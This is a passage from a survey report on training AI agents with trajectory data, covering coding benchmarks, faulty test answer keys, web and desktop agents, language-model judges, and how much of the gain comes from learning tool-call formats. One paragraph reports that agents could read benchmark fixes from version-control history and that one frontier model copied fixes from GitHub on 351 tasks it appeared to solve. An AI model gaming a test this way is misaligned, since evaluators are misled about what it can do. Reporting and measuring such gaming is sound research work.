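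The returns diminish partly because repeated attempts at the same issue are similar. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the open model GLM-5.1 attempt 300 issues five times each. One attempt per issue solved 58.4 issues on average, the second attempt added 13.1, and the fifth added only 3.4. When all five attempts at an issue failed, the agent had usually edited the same files each time.

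Li and colleagues therefore used the first five attempts to decide where a new attempt should branch. In one case, every failed attempt had edited the code and then gone on reading without running any tests. When a new attempt reached that point, their system briefly tried both reading on and running tests from the same state, then continued with the more promising option. A 124-billion-parameter model trained on 1,500 trajectories from this procedure scored 2.3 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and 1.6 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than a model trained on 1,500 independent attempts. When it did not use the earlier attempts, the procedure still produced more successful trajectories than independent sampling, but the model trained on them gained only 0.1 points on Multilingual, so the number of successes is a poor measure of a training set's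 quality.

Drawing trajectories from more projects also raises scores. Yang and colleagues kept the number of trajectories at 700 and drew them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. The difficulty of the tasks made no clear difference. Four training sets of increasing difficulty produced scores of 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

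It is less clear that tasks have to be real. Zhao and colleagues ran SWE-Gym's and SWE-smith's tasks through their own pipeline, with the same starting model. The results were 54.8% and 54.6%, a difference of one issue out of 500, though they concluded that real data is more effective than artificial data. In Yang and colleagues' smaller comparison, bugs that a program inserted mechanically were almost as useful as reversed real changes (8.6% against 9.2%, well within the error margins). Bugs that a language model introduced on request were less useful, at 5.7%.

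Zhao and colleagues' 54.8% came from the same SWE-Gym tasks that produced 20.6% in 2024. The 34-point gain came with a newer student, a newer teacher and a new round of sampling. Their own, far larger set of tasks added another nine points.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Many of those SWE-Gym tasks are faulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had two language models look for tests that reject correct fixes. They counted a task as faulty only if one of the models could write a reasonable fix that the tests rejected. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% were faulty. In one, the bug report describes only a change to a single function, but the hidden test also requires a second change. The agent made the described change in 30 of 40 attempts and got no reward for any of them.

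This matters most for RL, where the tests determine the reward. Zhang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. They tested on the 397 Verified tasks they had not used to choose checkpoints.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
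| original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Tests that reject correct fixes do harm mainly in tasks that the model sometimes solves, because the reward can favor attempts that happen to match an unstated detail, such as the exact wording of a warning. Trainers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard, but this leaves all the sometimes-solved tasks in place. Among the original tasks, 74% of the never-solved ones had a test that rejects correct fixes, but these cause little harm because the model learns almost nothing from them during RL.

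Tests can also be too lenient. In the audited tasks, about a quarter of the changes that passed broke something else. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught some of these mistakes, but the trained model's scores did not detectably change. The benchmarks' own tests also miss such mistakes, so making fewer of them would not raise the model's scores.

### Teachers, size and starting models

In supervised fine-tuning, students have so far scored lower than their teachers wherever both scores are known. Yang and colleagues' student scored 40.2%, and its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 58.2%. Ludwig and colleagues' student scored 62.2% to its teacher's 69.6%, and Zhao and colleagues' student scored 64.0% to its teacher's 73.1%. The gap has narrowed from 18 points to between seven and nine. A better teacher makes a higher score possible but doesn't guarantee it. MiniMax-M2.5, one of Ahmad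 and colleagues' two teachers, scores 80.2%, yet their student did no better than the others.

Larger students score higher, but size matters less than it did. SWE-HERO scores 52.7% with 7 billion parameters, 60.8% with 14 billion and 62.2% with 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version beats Kimi-Dev-72B, a 2025 model ten times its size, which *ANTE* (2026) lists at 48.6%. But larger models seem to gain more from additional trajectories, according to *SWE-Dev* (2025) and Pan and colleagues.

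The starting model has the largest effect on the size of the gain. Ahmad and colleagues trained two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model on the same trajectories and tested both under OpenHands. The general-purpose version gained 34 points, rising from 22.0% to 56.0%. The version that its developer had already specialized for coding gained about 7 points, rising from about 50% to 57.0%. Claims such as "tripled its score" therefore depend a good deal on how unprepared the starting model was.

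Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, Qwen3.5-9B already scored 57.2%, nearly three times the score of Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which was more than three times as large. Training on the original SWE-Gym tasks added three percentage points.

### Beside the frontier

The fine-tuned research models remain well behind the best commercial ones. Claude Fable 5's 95.0% on Verified is about 30 points above the highest score in the table. Open models that companies trained themselves score in between. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 in one common setup, 76.5% for MiniMax M2.7 and 72.7% for GLM 5.1. Both open models are also much larger than the research models. Scores still depend on the setup. *SWE-Touch* reports 57.2% for Qwen3-Coder-480B, while Ludwig and colleagues measured 69.6%.

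Verified cannot show the distance precisely, because the leading models have almost no room left on it while weaker models can still catch up.

The other problem is contamination, meaning that answers from the test have reached the model. The training sets are fairly clean, because Pan, Yang, Zhao and their colleagues all excluded the projects that appear in the benchmark. But the starting models were trained on much of GitHub, and a newer one may have memorized more fixes, so comparing a 2026 model with a 2024 model on Verified is risky. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of Qwen3.5-9B's high starting score, because the model did almost as well on the newer SWE-bench Pro (53.8%), although those tasks are also public.

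An agent can also find the answer during the test. Early SWE-bench environments contained the project's later history, including the fix, and an agent could read it with an ordinary version-control command. Ludwig and colleagues removed that history before testing. For most of the older models in their comparison, they could not say whether the score included such lookups. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix online. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

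Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and cut off the agents' internet access. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solve 97.5% and 95.6%. The lowest score they list is 87.2%, for Claude Haiku 5.5. Training on the audited tasks brought Zhang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model to 56.2% on this version, under a different scaffold and budget. A 30-billion-parameter student would probably do better, but the 31-point gap to the weakest commercial model on the list is too large for contamination to explain. The best models have little room left to improve on this benchmark as well. They still differ clearly only on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where Claude Opus 5 solves 98.0%, Kimi K3 88.2% and GLM-5.3 84.3%.

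## How well does it work for web browsing and computer use?

Fine-tuning on trajectories raises scores on web and desktop tasks about as much as it does in software engineering. In November 2026, it raised an open 27-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.6 to 80.2, six points below a leading commercial model's. These scores are harder to interpret than coding scores because websites change, language models often do the grading, and better tools can produce large gains without any training.

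### Finding the right button

Unlike coding agents, which read and write text, web and desktop agents have to use interfaces designed for people, acting through clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. Some scaffolds describe the page to the model in text, usually as an accessibility tree, the list of buttons, links and fields that browsers build for screen readers. Each element has a number, so the model can write `click [1234]`. Other scaffolds send a screenshot, and the model gives the coordinates to click.

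Finding the right element, which researchers call grounding, is a separate skill from deciding what to do. Suppose a guest asks an agent to move the start of her stay by a day. The agent has to work out that it should change the arrival date, then select the arrival field instead of the departure field beside it. An agent with poor grounding can plan correctly and still fail because it selects the wrong field.

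Accessibility trees and screenshots both have drawbacks as ways of showing a page to the model. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara et al., 2025) points out that accessibility trees are often badly maintained or missing, and can list hidden elements that do nothing. Screenshots avoid these problems but can take up thousands of tokens each. Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, therefore sees only the latest three screenshots, along with the text of its earlier thoughts and actions. To use a price from a page it can no longer see, it must have recorded the price earlier, which it can do with a "memorize" action.

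### Where the trajectories come from

Trainers of coding agents can get millions of problems with known solutions from GitHub. No similar archive exists of people clicking through websites, so trainers of web agents have to make their own.

The most direct way to collect trajectories is to record people doing the tasks, but this is slow and the datasets are small. Mind2Web, an early one, has 1,009 trajectories from 137 websites, according to *BrowserForge* (2026). OpenCUA, an open project from 2025, also trained on human recordings. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such data as good, but too expensive to collect at scale and too narrow in the applications it covers.

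Tutorials are a cheaper source of trajectories. *AgentTrek* (2024) had an agent follow written web tutorials in a browser and saved the resulting trajectories. *Explorer* (2025) notes that tutorials cover common tasks well but few kinds of website. Its agents explored pages and worked out tasks as they went, producing 94,000 trajectories from 49,000 web addresses.

Yu and colleagues searched YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for tutorial videos about more than 650 applications and transcribed the narration. Their software marks a likely action wherever the narrator uses a word such as "click" or "drag" around the time the screen suddenly changes. A language model then compares the frames before and after and writes down the action. These reconstructions contain mistakes, so Yu and colleagues also break them into short reusable skills, combine the skills into new tasks with automatic checks, and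 have an agent attempt those tasks on virtual computers.

Agents rarely complete long tasks on the first attempt. When an attempt fails, a model estimates where the agent went wrong, and the system restores a snapshot of the computer from before that step. On tasks that combine 20 skills across five applications, 32.8% of attempts succeeded with this method, compared with 1.9% when the agent restarted from the beginning the same number of times.

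*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reversed the usual order by labelling the task after the agent had acted. A language model that invents tasks from a site's front page will propose some that are impossible and miss those that depend on pages deeper in the site. *NNetNav* instead lets an agent explore the site in the role of an invented user. After every four actions, a language model tries to write an instruction that those actions would have carried out. If it finds a sensible one, the system saves the example and lets the agent continue; otherwise, it drops the attempt. This produced more than 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites. In a smaller comparison with equal amounts of data, a model trained on these explorations scored 7.2% on WebArena, compared with 4.2% for one trained on tasks invented in advance.

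Awadallah and colleagues invented tasks in advance and then filtered the attempts heavily. One agent plans, another operates the browser, and three language-model judges check the result. The first judge compares the actions and answer with the task. The second writes a marking scheme and requires 80% of the points. The third looks for evidence in the most relevant screenshots, which helps it catch invented facts. Only 9% of attempts at buying a single item passed, and only 3% of attempts at booking flights. Using a commercial service that hosts browser sessions raised these rates to 35% and 11%. The final dataset has 145,603 trajectories, at roughly $1 each. Most are short, and the average is 6.9 steps.

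The judges agreed with human reviewers 83.3% of the time and wrongly accepted 16.7% of failed attempts, so a model trained on a dataset like this will learn some mistakes.

### Web agents

The table lists representative results, mostly from 2024 and 2025. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 tasks from the self-hosted WebArena, while WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and GitHub. A dash means the starting model's score is missing.

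| Agent | Starting model | Training | Benchmark | Before → after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | RL on generated tasks | WebArena-Lite | 4.8% → 42.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| NNetNav, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, 4,695 explorations of WebArena sites | WebArena | 1.0% → 16.3% | Murty and colleagues |
| NNetNav, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, 5,577 explorations of live sites | WebVoyager | 4.4% → 35.2% | Murty and colleagues |
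| AgentTrek, 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on replayed tutorials | WebArena | – → 16.3% | Murty and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | extensive RL | WebVoyager | – → 66.4% | Awadallah and colleagues |
| Fara-7B, 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SFT, 145,603 trajectories | WebVoyager | – → 73.5% | Awadallah and colleagues |
| WebGym, 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | RL on realistic web tasks | its own test tasks | 26.2% → 42.9% | *WebGym* (2026) |

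The largest gain on self-hosted sites came from RL. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had only about a thousand human-made training tasks for these sites, so its system generated new tasks based on the ones the agent had just failed. A second trained model used the agent's actions and the final page to classify each task as done or not done, and that result was the reward. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 20.6% for the same Llama model after SFT alone. By this report's calculation, the two papers suggest that SFT supplied about 16 of the 38 points and RL the other 22, though the split is rough because the experiments were separate.

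On the web, as in software engineering, RL usually follows some imitation learning. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared several starting points for RL in *WebAgent-R1* and concluded that this initial imitation matters. *OpenWebRL* (2026) starts with a small set of trajectories from a stronger open model, because small models often don't know enough about websites to begin on their own.

Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B come from the same starting model, but their different training led to clearly different results on harder tasks. On WebTailBench, a set of 609 live-web tasks that Awadallah and colleagues wrote, Fara-7B scored 38.4% and UI-TARS 19.5%. The researchers give no score for the starting model as an agent, so the size of the gain from training is unknown. However, versions of Fara-7B trained on 1% and 10% of the data did much worse than the full version.

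### Desktop agents

By late 2026, the strongest results were on desktop benchmarks. Yu and colleagues tested their own agent and its competitors under one protocol. In these tests, agents could use only a mouse and keyboard on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0, but could also run shell commands on WeaveBench and Agents' Last Exam. The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit, so they are much higher than the share of tasks each model fully completes.

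| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | WeaveBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B, the starting model | 54.6 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 1.3 |
| CUA-Master-27B | 80.2 | 36.9 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.6 | 24.0 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, from Qwen's developer | 81.2 | 36.5 | 14.1 | 19.1 |
| EvoCUA-1.5-32B | 62.9 | 6.9 | – | – |
| OpenCUA-72B | 59.3 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 55.7 | 28.3 |

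Yu and colleagues trained CUA-Master with three rounds of SFT, ending with about 115,000 tasks and their trajectories. After each round, they collected more data for the applications that still caused trouble. They then applied RL on about 12,000 tasks. By that point SFT was adding little on the easier benchmarks, but RL added roughly 15 points on both OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. By this report's calculation, RL contributed about two fifths of the total gain on OSWorld 2.0 and more than three fifths on Agents' Last Exam.

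The starting model's score of 0.8 on OSWorld 2.0 is surprisingly low, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress and the same model completes more than half of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. It probably failed on long tasks for some general reason, rather than because it lacked each of the skills they require. If so, part of the increase to 36.9 came from fixing that problem.

Stronger annotator models, which write the tasks and label the data, produced larger gains. When Yu and colleagues had the model they were training act as its own annotator, it improved only a little.

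High scores on OSWorld-Verified can also be specific to that benchmark. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested published agents on newly built desktop tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which had a reported OSWorld score of 52.3%, solved 5.7% of the new tasks, and EvoCUA-8B, which had a reported score of 46.1%, solved 10.9%. Kimi K2.6, a much larger general model, solved 58.8%, compared with the 72.7 that Yu and colleagues measured for it on OSWorld-Verified. All three models scored lower on the new tasks, but the scores of the two small specialist models fell far more.

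Some projects also train on the benchmark itself. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains on OSWorld-Verified tasks and holds out only two categories, so its overall score partly measures performance on tasks the model trained on. CUA-Master improved more broadly, gaining 15.5 points on a Windows benchmark (40.7 to 56.2) and 12.6 on a macOS one (30.4 to 43.0).

### Better aim or better plans?

Fara-7B provides the clearest measurement of grounding, the ability to locate elements on a screen. On ScreenSpot-v2, where a model must locate one element in a single screenshot, the starting model was right 86.6% of the time and Fara-7B 89.3%, so most of this ability was present before fine-tuning.

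Even so, small differences in click accuracy can add up. If a task took ten clicks and any missed click made it fail, the starting model would complete it 24% of the time and Fara-7B 32%, by this report's calculation. Agents can usually recover from a missed click, so the real effect should be smaller.

*BrowserForge* suggests the same. It froze the part of the model that processes images and trained only the language part, yet the model still became a much better web agent. The model's basic vision therefore did not improve, though the language part may have learned to point more accurately.

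Knowledge of particular websites seems to matter more. Murty and colleagues trained one model only on WebArena's sites and another only on live sites. The first scored higher on WebArena (16.3% vs. 9.5%), and the second scored higher on WebVoyager (35.2% vs. 28.1%). The untrained model scored only 1.0% on WebArena and 4.4% on WebVoyager, so much of what each model learned carried over to the other benchmark.

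A newer experiment supports the same point, though it wasn't designed to test it. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks with text descriptions of the pages and a limit of 15 or 25 actions. Its best score from the automatic grader was 30.9%, while Qi and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had reached 42.4% two years earlier. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, but the older model had practised on these five websites and in this kind of action format. The two setups were not identical, so the comparison is only suggestive.

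Part of the gain also comes from learning the format, though this is hard to isolate. Fara-7B's teacher read accessibility trees and chose numbered elements. Before training, Awadallah and colleagues replaced each number with the coordinates of the element's centre, so the student had to learn both the teacher's decisions and a different way of acting on them. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 302 demonstrations that the same model had produced, and its WebArena score rose from 1.0% to 5.3%. Since no stronger model was involved, it must have become better at using what it already knew, or learned something about the sites by exploring them.

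The failures that remain after training mostly come from losing track of the task. Murty and colleagues found that their best models clicked and searched accurately but went in loops and took redundant steps. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed GPT-5.5 attempts and found many of the same problems, along with premature answers, half-finished forms and invalid actions. On longer tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* reports that leading agents forget stated constraints, miss messages that arrive while they work, and guess instead of asking the user. These agents spend less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own mistakes.

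None of these experiments measures planning separately before and after training. They do make it unlikely that better aim explains most of the gains.

### Judges and moving websites

Live-web benchmarks use a language model to judge from screenshots whether the agent succeeded, because a test script can check the files on a virtual computer but has no access to a database like Amazon's. The model's scores can be too high. GPT-4o scored Fara-7B at 73.5% on WebVoyager, while human graders at Browserbase, the company that hosted the browsers, put it at 62%. The human graders also gave the other models lower scores than GPT-4o had.

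The rules that grade WebArena tend to make the opposite error, marking successful attempts as failures. Gan and colleagues reviewed every GPT-5.5 attempt marked as failed across four setups and found that 47 had succeeded. Some had given the right answer in an unexpected format, and others had made the right change on the site but the rule did not detect it. Correcting these grades raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Gan and colleagues did not check the passing attempts for failures, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

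The judges that grade WebTailBench also filtered Fara-7B's training data, which may give Fara-7B an advantage over UI-TARS. The judges' errors also favor weak agents over strong ones. With the error rates that Awadallah and colleagues give, an agent that truly solved 20% of tasks would score about 30%, while one that solved 50% would score about 49%, by this report's calculation.

Scores on live websites are hard to compare because the sites change. Awadallah and colleagues removed about 48 WebVoyager tasks that had become impossible and updated the dates in another 50, while Murty and colleagues had dropped every task on Google Flights and Booking. NNetNav's WebVoyager score in the table above therefore comes from a different set of tasks and a different year than the scores for UI-TARS and Fara-7B. Some sites also block automated visitors, which Awadallah and colleagues think is why every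 agent did badly on real-estate tasks. They ran each test three times and restarted attempts when a page failed to load, but repeating tests doesn't make a 2025 score comparable with one from 2024.

*WebFactory* (2026) avoids these problems by training on fixed offline copies of websites. OSWorld 2.0 similarly hosts its own versions of 31 web services, and only 11.5% of its total score depends on grading by language models.

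Even when papers host the sites, they may test on different tasks. *SynWeaver* (2026) uses 226 of WebArena's 812 tasks, taking one from each group of similar tasks and leaving out those that span several sites. *AutoSurfer* (2026) also leaves out the map tasks because the map site had a fault, which leaves 194 by this report's count.

The setup can change a model's score substantially, even on identical tasks. Yu and colleagues measured a partial-credit score of 36.5 for Qwen-3.8-27B on OSWorld 2.0, while Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, measured 20.7.

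### A better interface for the same model

Agashe and colleagues then asked how much they could improve that model without training it. Their system, Agent S4, gives the agent a repository of small programs with notes on when to use them, and lets it run code. For an expense claim, the agent with only a mouse and keyboard opened receipts one email at a time and clicked through download warnings. With the repository, it read the whole mailbox as text in one call and downloaded the attachments directly.

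A second agent, running on the same model, improves the repository. It reads records of the first agent's attempts at synthetic tasks, which are not marked as successes or failures, and looks for steps that a new program could make easier. It then revises one version of the repository or combines two. Each new version is tested on 15 real benchmark tasks that the second agent never sees, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the basis for later ones. After 30 new versions, Agashe and colleagues chose the best one and ran the full benchmark with it. They did this separately for OSWorld 2.0 and ScienceBoard, which has 169 tasks in six scientific programs.

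| Setup, with Qwen-3.8-27B throughout | ScienceBoard | OSWorld 2.0, fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| fixed interface | 41.4% | 5.6% |
| running code, no repository | – | 15.7% |
| running code, seed repository | 55.0% | 19.4% |
| running code, evolved repository | 58.6% | 21.3% |

The evolution itself added little. The evolved repository solved six more of ScienceBoard's 169 tasks than the seed repository did, and two more of OSWorld 2.0's 108. Scores vary more than that between runs. One version of the ScienceBoard repository solved 11 of the 15 selection tasks on its first run and, by this report's calculation, seven on its second. The full benchmarks also include those 15 tasks, which gives the evolved version a slight advantage.

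Most of the improvement on OSWorld 2.0 came before the agent had any repository, when it was first able to run code directly and went from six solved tasks to 17. That step also replaced the harness, including how it manages the model's memory of the task, so running code may not explain the whole gain. With the seed repository, the agent solved four more tasks. Agashe and colleagues compare their final 21.3% with the 20.6% of Claude Opus 4.8, but Claude had to work through a fixed interface.

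Simpler methods can also help. Gan and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, check the result of each action and keep written notes on its progress. Its WebArena-Lite score rose from 13.9% to 18.8%, a gain of eight tasks.

The benefit of training also depends on which tools the model can use. On WeaveBench, Yu and colleagues' trained model scored 43.9 when it could use both the screen and shell commands, but 11.5 with shell commands alone and 6.6 with the screen alone. Its untrained starting model scored 13.5 with both, higher than the trained model with either one. This is an extreme case because WeaveBench favors agents that can combine the two, but it shows that a low score with only a mouse and keyboard is weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

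## How much of the gain is learning the format of tool calls?

The share depends on the starting model and the task. In SWE-Gym, fewer loops and missing edits explain at most about a third of the largest model's gain. For a newer model that could already call tools, training on tool calls without the reasoning behind them added nothing. But in a text game about household chores, almost all of the gain disappeared when researchers renamed the tools.

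Training on trajectories can teach the format of tool calls (valid syntax and the right tool names), the conventions of the scaffold, and task skill, including planning. These are hard to separate. For example, an agent that runs the same search ten times may have misread the format of the output, or it may be unable to plan a better next step.

Researchers can try to estimate how much of the gain comes from learning the format by counting attempts that fail in recognizable ways, using the scaffold to restrict what the model writes, training on format alone, renaming the tools, or training on trajectories with wrong or unchecked solutions. None of these tests completely isolates the effect of format.

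### Loops and empty patches

Pan and colleagues counted how often agents got stuck in a loop, meaning they took the same action three times in a row, and how often they left an empty patch, meaning they never edited the project's code. They tested three model sizes on two benchmarks, and training cut the loop rate by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points in five of the six comparisons.

The table shows their results on SWE-bench Verified. The last three columns are this report's calculations of how many points each model would have gained if these breakdowns had stopped and nothing else had changed.

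| Model size | Loops, before → after | Empty patches, before → after | Actual gain | No loops | No empty patches | Neither, if they never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 39.6% → 21.0% | 45.8% → 33.8% | 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 14 billion | 32.1% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 14.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 13.4 |
| 32 billion | 29.4% → 23.8% | 9.5% → 13.8% | 13.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

Before training, the largest model resolved 7.0% of the issues and looped on 29.4%. If looping attempts never succeed, the other 70.6% succeeded at a rate of 7.0/0.706, or about 9.9%. If the looping attempts had succeeded at the same rate, the overall score would also have been about 9.9%, so ending every loop would explain about 3 of the 13.6 points gained. But training reduced looping by only 5.6 points, which would account for about 0.6 points of the gain.

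An agent that edits nothing can't fix a bug, so the first assumption is safe for empty patches. The other attempts succeeded 7.7% of the time (7.0/0.905), so eliminating empty patches would raise the success rate by 0.7 points. But the largest model produced slightly more empty patches after training.

Even if no attempt had both problems, ending both would explain only a third of the largest model's gain. For the two smaller models, the same calculation gives more than the whole gain, so ending both problems could explain all of it. But the two problems probably overlap a lot, since an agent that keeps repeating a search never starts editing. If they overlapped as much as possible, ending both would add only 1.5 points for the smallest model and 3.3 for the middle one.

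The calculation also assumes that the rescued attempts would succeed as often as the others, which is probably too generous. When Pan and colleagues used self-training under MoatlessTools, their 32-billion-parameter model's empty patches fell from 24.3% to 9.7% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. At the average success rate, the extra patches should have resolved about 11 more issues. The model resolved only two more, so the issues that had left it without a patch were probably harder than the rest.

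However, these counts miss smaller format problems, such as a malformed edit that wastes a few turns before the agent gets it right. They also don't show why an agent looped. Format can be the cause. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) report in *SERA* that their trained agent sometimes keeps checking a correct edit when the tool output differs slightly from what it saw in training, even just in spacing. But a large gain doesn't require fewer loops. On SWE-bench Lite, the largest SWE-Gym model looped slightly more often after training (18.1% against 16.7%), while its resolve rate rose by more than 12 points.

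### A scaffold with less room for error

Using a more restrictive scaffold helped the 32-billion-parameter model more than fine-tuning did. The model resolved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite under the fixed stages of MoatlessTools before fine-tuning, but only 15.3% under OpenHands after fine-tuning.

The MoatlessTools comparison is the closest thing in SWE-Gym to a test with constrained output, but MoatlessTools constrains much more than syntax. It also controls when the model searches and when it edits, so it handles scaffold conventions and part of the planning. Visible breakdowns explain at most a third of the gain under OpenHands, so format alone is not a good explanation for the whole difference between the scaffolds. The untrained model could evidently write many of the right fixes but had trouble organizing a long attempt.

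Command-line agents show a similar pattern. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 for a scaffold that requires every reply to be structured text with an analysis, a plan and commands. With fine-tuning, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 2.5% to 13.0% for the smallest model, from 4.0% to 20.2% for the middle one and from 3.4% to 27.4% for the largest.

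Larger models usually do better, so something other than general ability may have limited the largest model before training. Format and conventions are the obvious candidates, though the tasks may have been too hard for all three models. Even after training, the largest model solved none of the 11 tasks in mathematics and scientific computing.

### Learning the interface by itself

*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate format from reasoning in the training data. It used Llama 2, so the results are dated, but few later projects have addressed the question as directly. During ordinary agent training, the model soon had almost nothing left to learn about the format but still had much to learn about the content. The loss on formatted text quickly fell to 0.04, while the loss on the content was still 0.54. By this report's calculation, those losses correspond to typical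 probabilities of about 96% and 58% per token.

They then rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversation and added a small set of examples that taught the required formats. With the same underlying tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, rose from 61.8 to 64.9. They also divided the rewritten data by skill and halved the data for one skill at a time.

| Training data | T-Eval | HotpotQA |
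|---|---|---|
| all of it | 64.9 | 27.9 |
| half the reasoning data | 63.8 | 27.4 |
| half the data on filling in arguments | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| half the data on choosing tools | 65.3 | 29.0 |
| half the format data | 65.9 | 27.5 |

On T-Eval, the reasoning data mattered more to the model's performance than the format data. On the HotpotQA questions, halving either one lowered the score by about half a point, so the evidence that reasoning data matters more is weaker than it first appears.

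*Agent-FLAN* shows that a model can learn a format from little data. Learning the format of tool calls could still account for most of the gain, even if it takes only the first few minutes of training, because a model that can't write a valid call fails every task.

In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can store the interface in its weights. They used an industrial maintenance benchmark with 23 tools. Normally, a list of every tool and its arguments takes up about 2,200 of the prompt's 2,400 tokens. They removed this list and fine-tuned two small models on about 1,700 examples.

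Each plan's score measures how well its choice of tools matched a reference plan, with 1 as a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 E4B scored 0 without a list of the tools, because it had no way of knowing their names, and 0.47 with the list. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.64 without the list, so it had learned the tool names and also become better at choosing among them.

Shemla and colleagues also trained the model on different parts of the data and had another model rate its plans from 1 to 5. Training only on facts about the tools gave a rating of 2.59, below the 2.88 of the untrained model with the list in its prompt. Training only on worked plans gave 3.90. The plans contain the tool names and also show when to use each tool. But there were more than twice as many plans as facts, and the test had only 30 scenarios, most of which the researchers scored without carrying out the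 plan.

Better documentation can also produce some of the same gains as training. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite tool descriptions. In one example, a tool looks up the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, the agent searched for the name of the law. When the description specified that the tool needed the work's full title, the agent searched for the *Principia*.

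They compared rewriting with fine-tuning the agent, a small Qwen3 model. The figures are the percentage of requests that it completed.

| Setup | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|
| untrained agent, original descriptions | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| untrained agent, rewritten descriptions | 40.1 | 62.1 |
| fine-tuned agent, original descriptions | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| fine-tuned agent, rewritten descriptions | 41.8 | 62.9 |

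On StableToolBench, rewriting the tool descriptions gained as much as fine-tuning the agent. Combining the two gained almost two points more than either alone, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the agent more than what the descriptions left out. By this report's calculation, about a third of the gain from fine-tuning overlapped with the gain from rewriting, but this share is very uncertain because the gains are small. On RestBench, whose tools come from services outside the training data, fine-tuning barely helped.

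### New names for the same tools

A model that has learned what a tool does should still be able to use it under a new name. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced tool names with synonyms in one test and with meaningless symbols in another. The prompt still explained what every tool did, and the tasks stayed the same.

The table shows Qwen3-8B before and after training on trajectories with the original names. The scores for new names are averages of the two tests. The last column gives the share of the gain that remained under the new names in each of four models Gu and colleagues trained. The averages and shares are this report's calculations.

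| Environment | Original names | New names | Gain that survived, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 | 85% to 93% |
| SciWorld (science experiments in text) | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 | 30% to 46% |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 | 7% at most |

In ALFWorld, the trained agents kept writing "go to" after the command changed to "navigate to", despite repeated messages from the environment that the old command was invalid. Untrained models almost never made this mistake.

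These shares are best read as a minimum for what the models learned beyond tool names. Qwen3-8B gained 5 points in ALFWorld from training but lost 14 when the names changed, which is more than it had gained. The habit of using the old names also interfered with abilities it had before training.

Earlier models were more fragile. One 2023 AgentTuning model's score fell from 61.2 to below 5 in a different version of WebShop. Chen and colleagues used conversational data to prevent such drops in their *Agent-FLAN* model. It held up in most environments, but its WebShop score still fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols.

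### Right format, wrong answer

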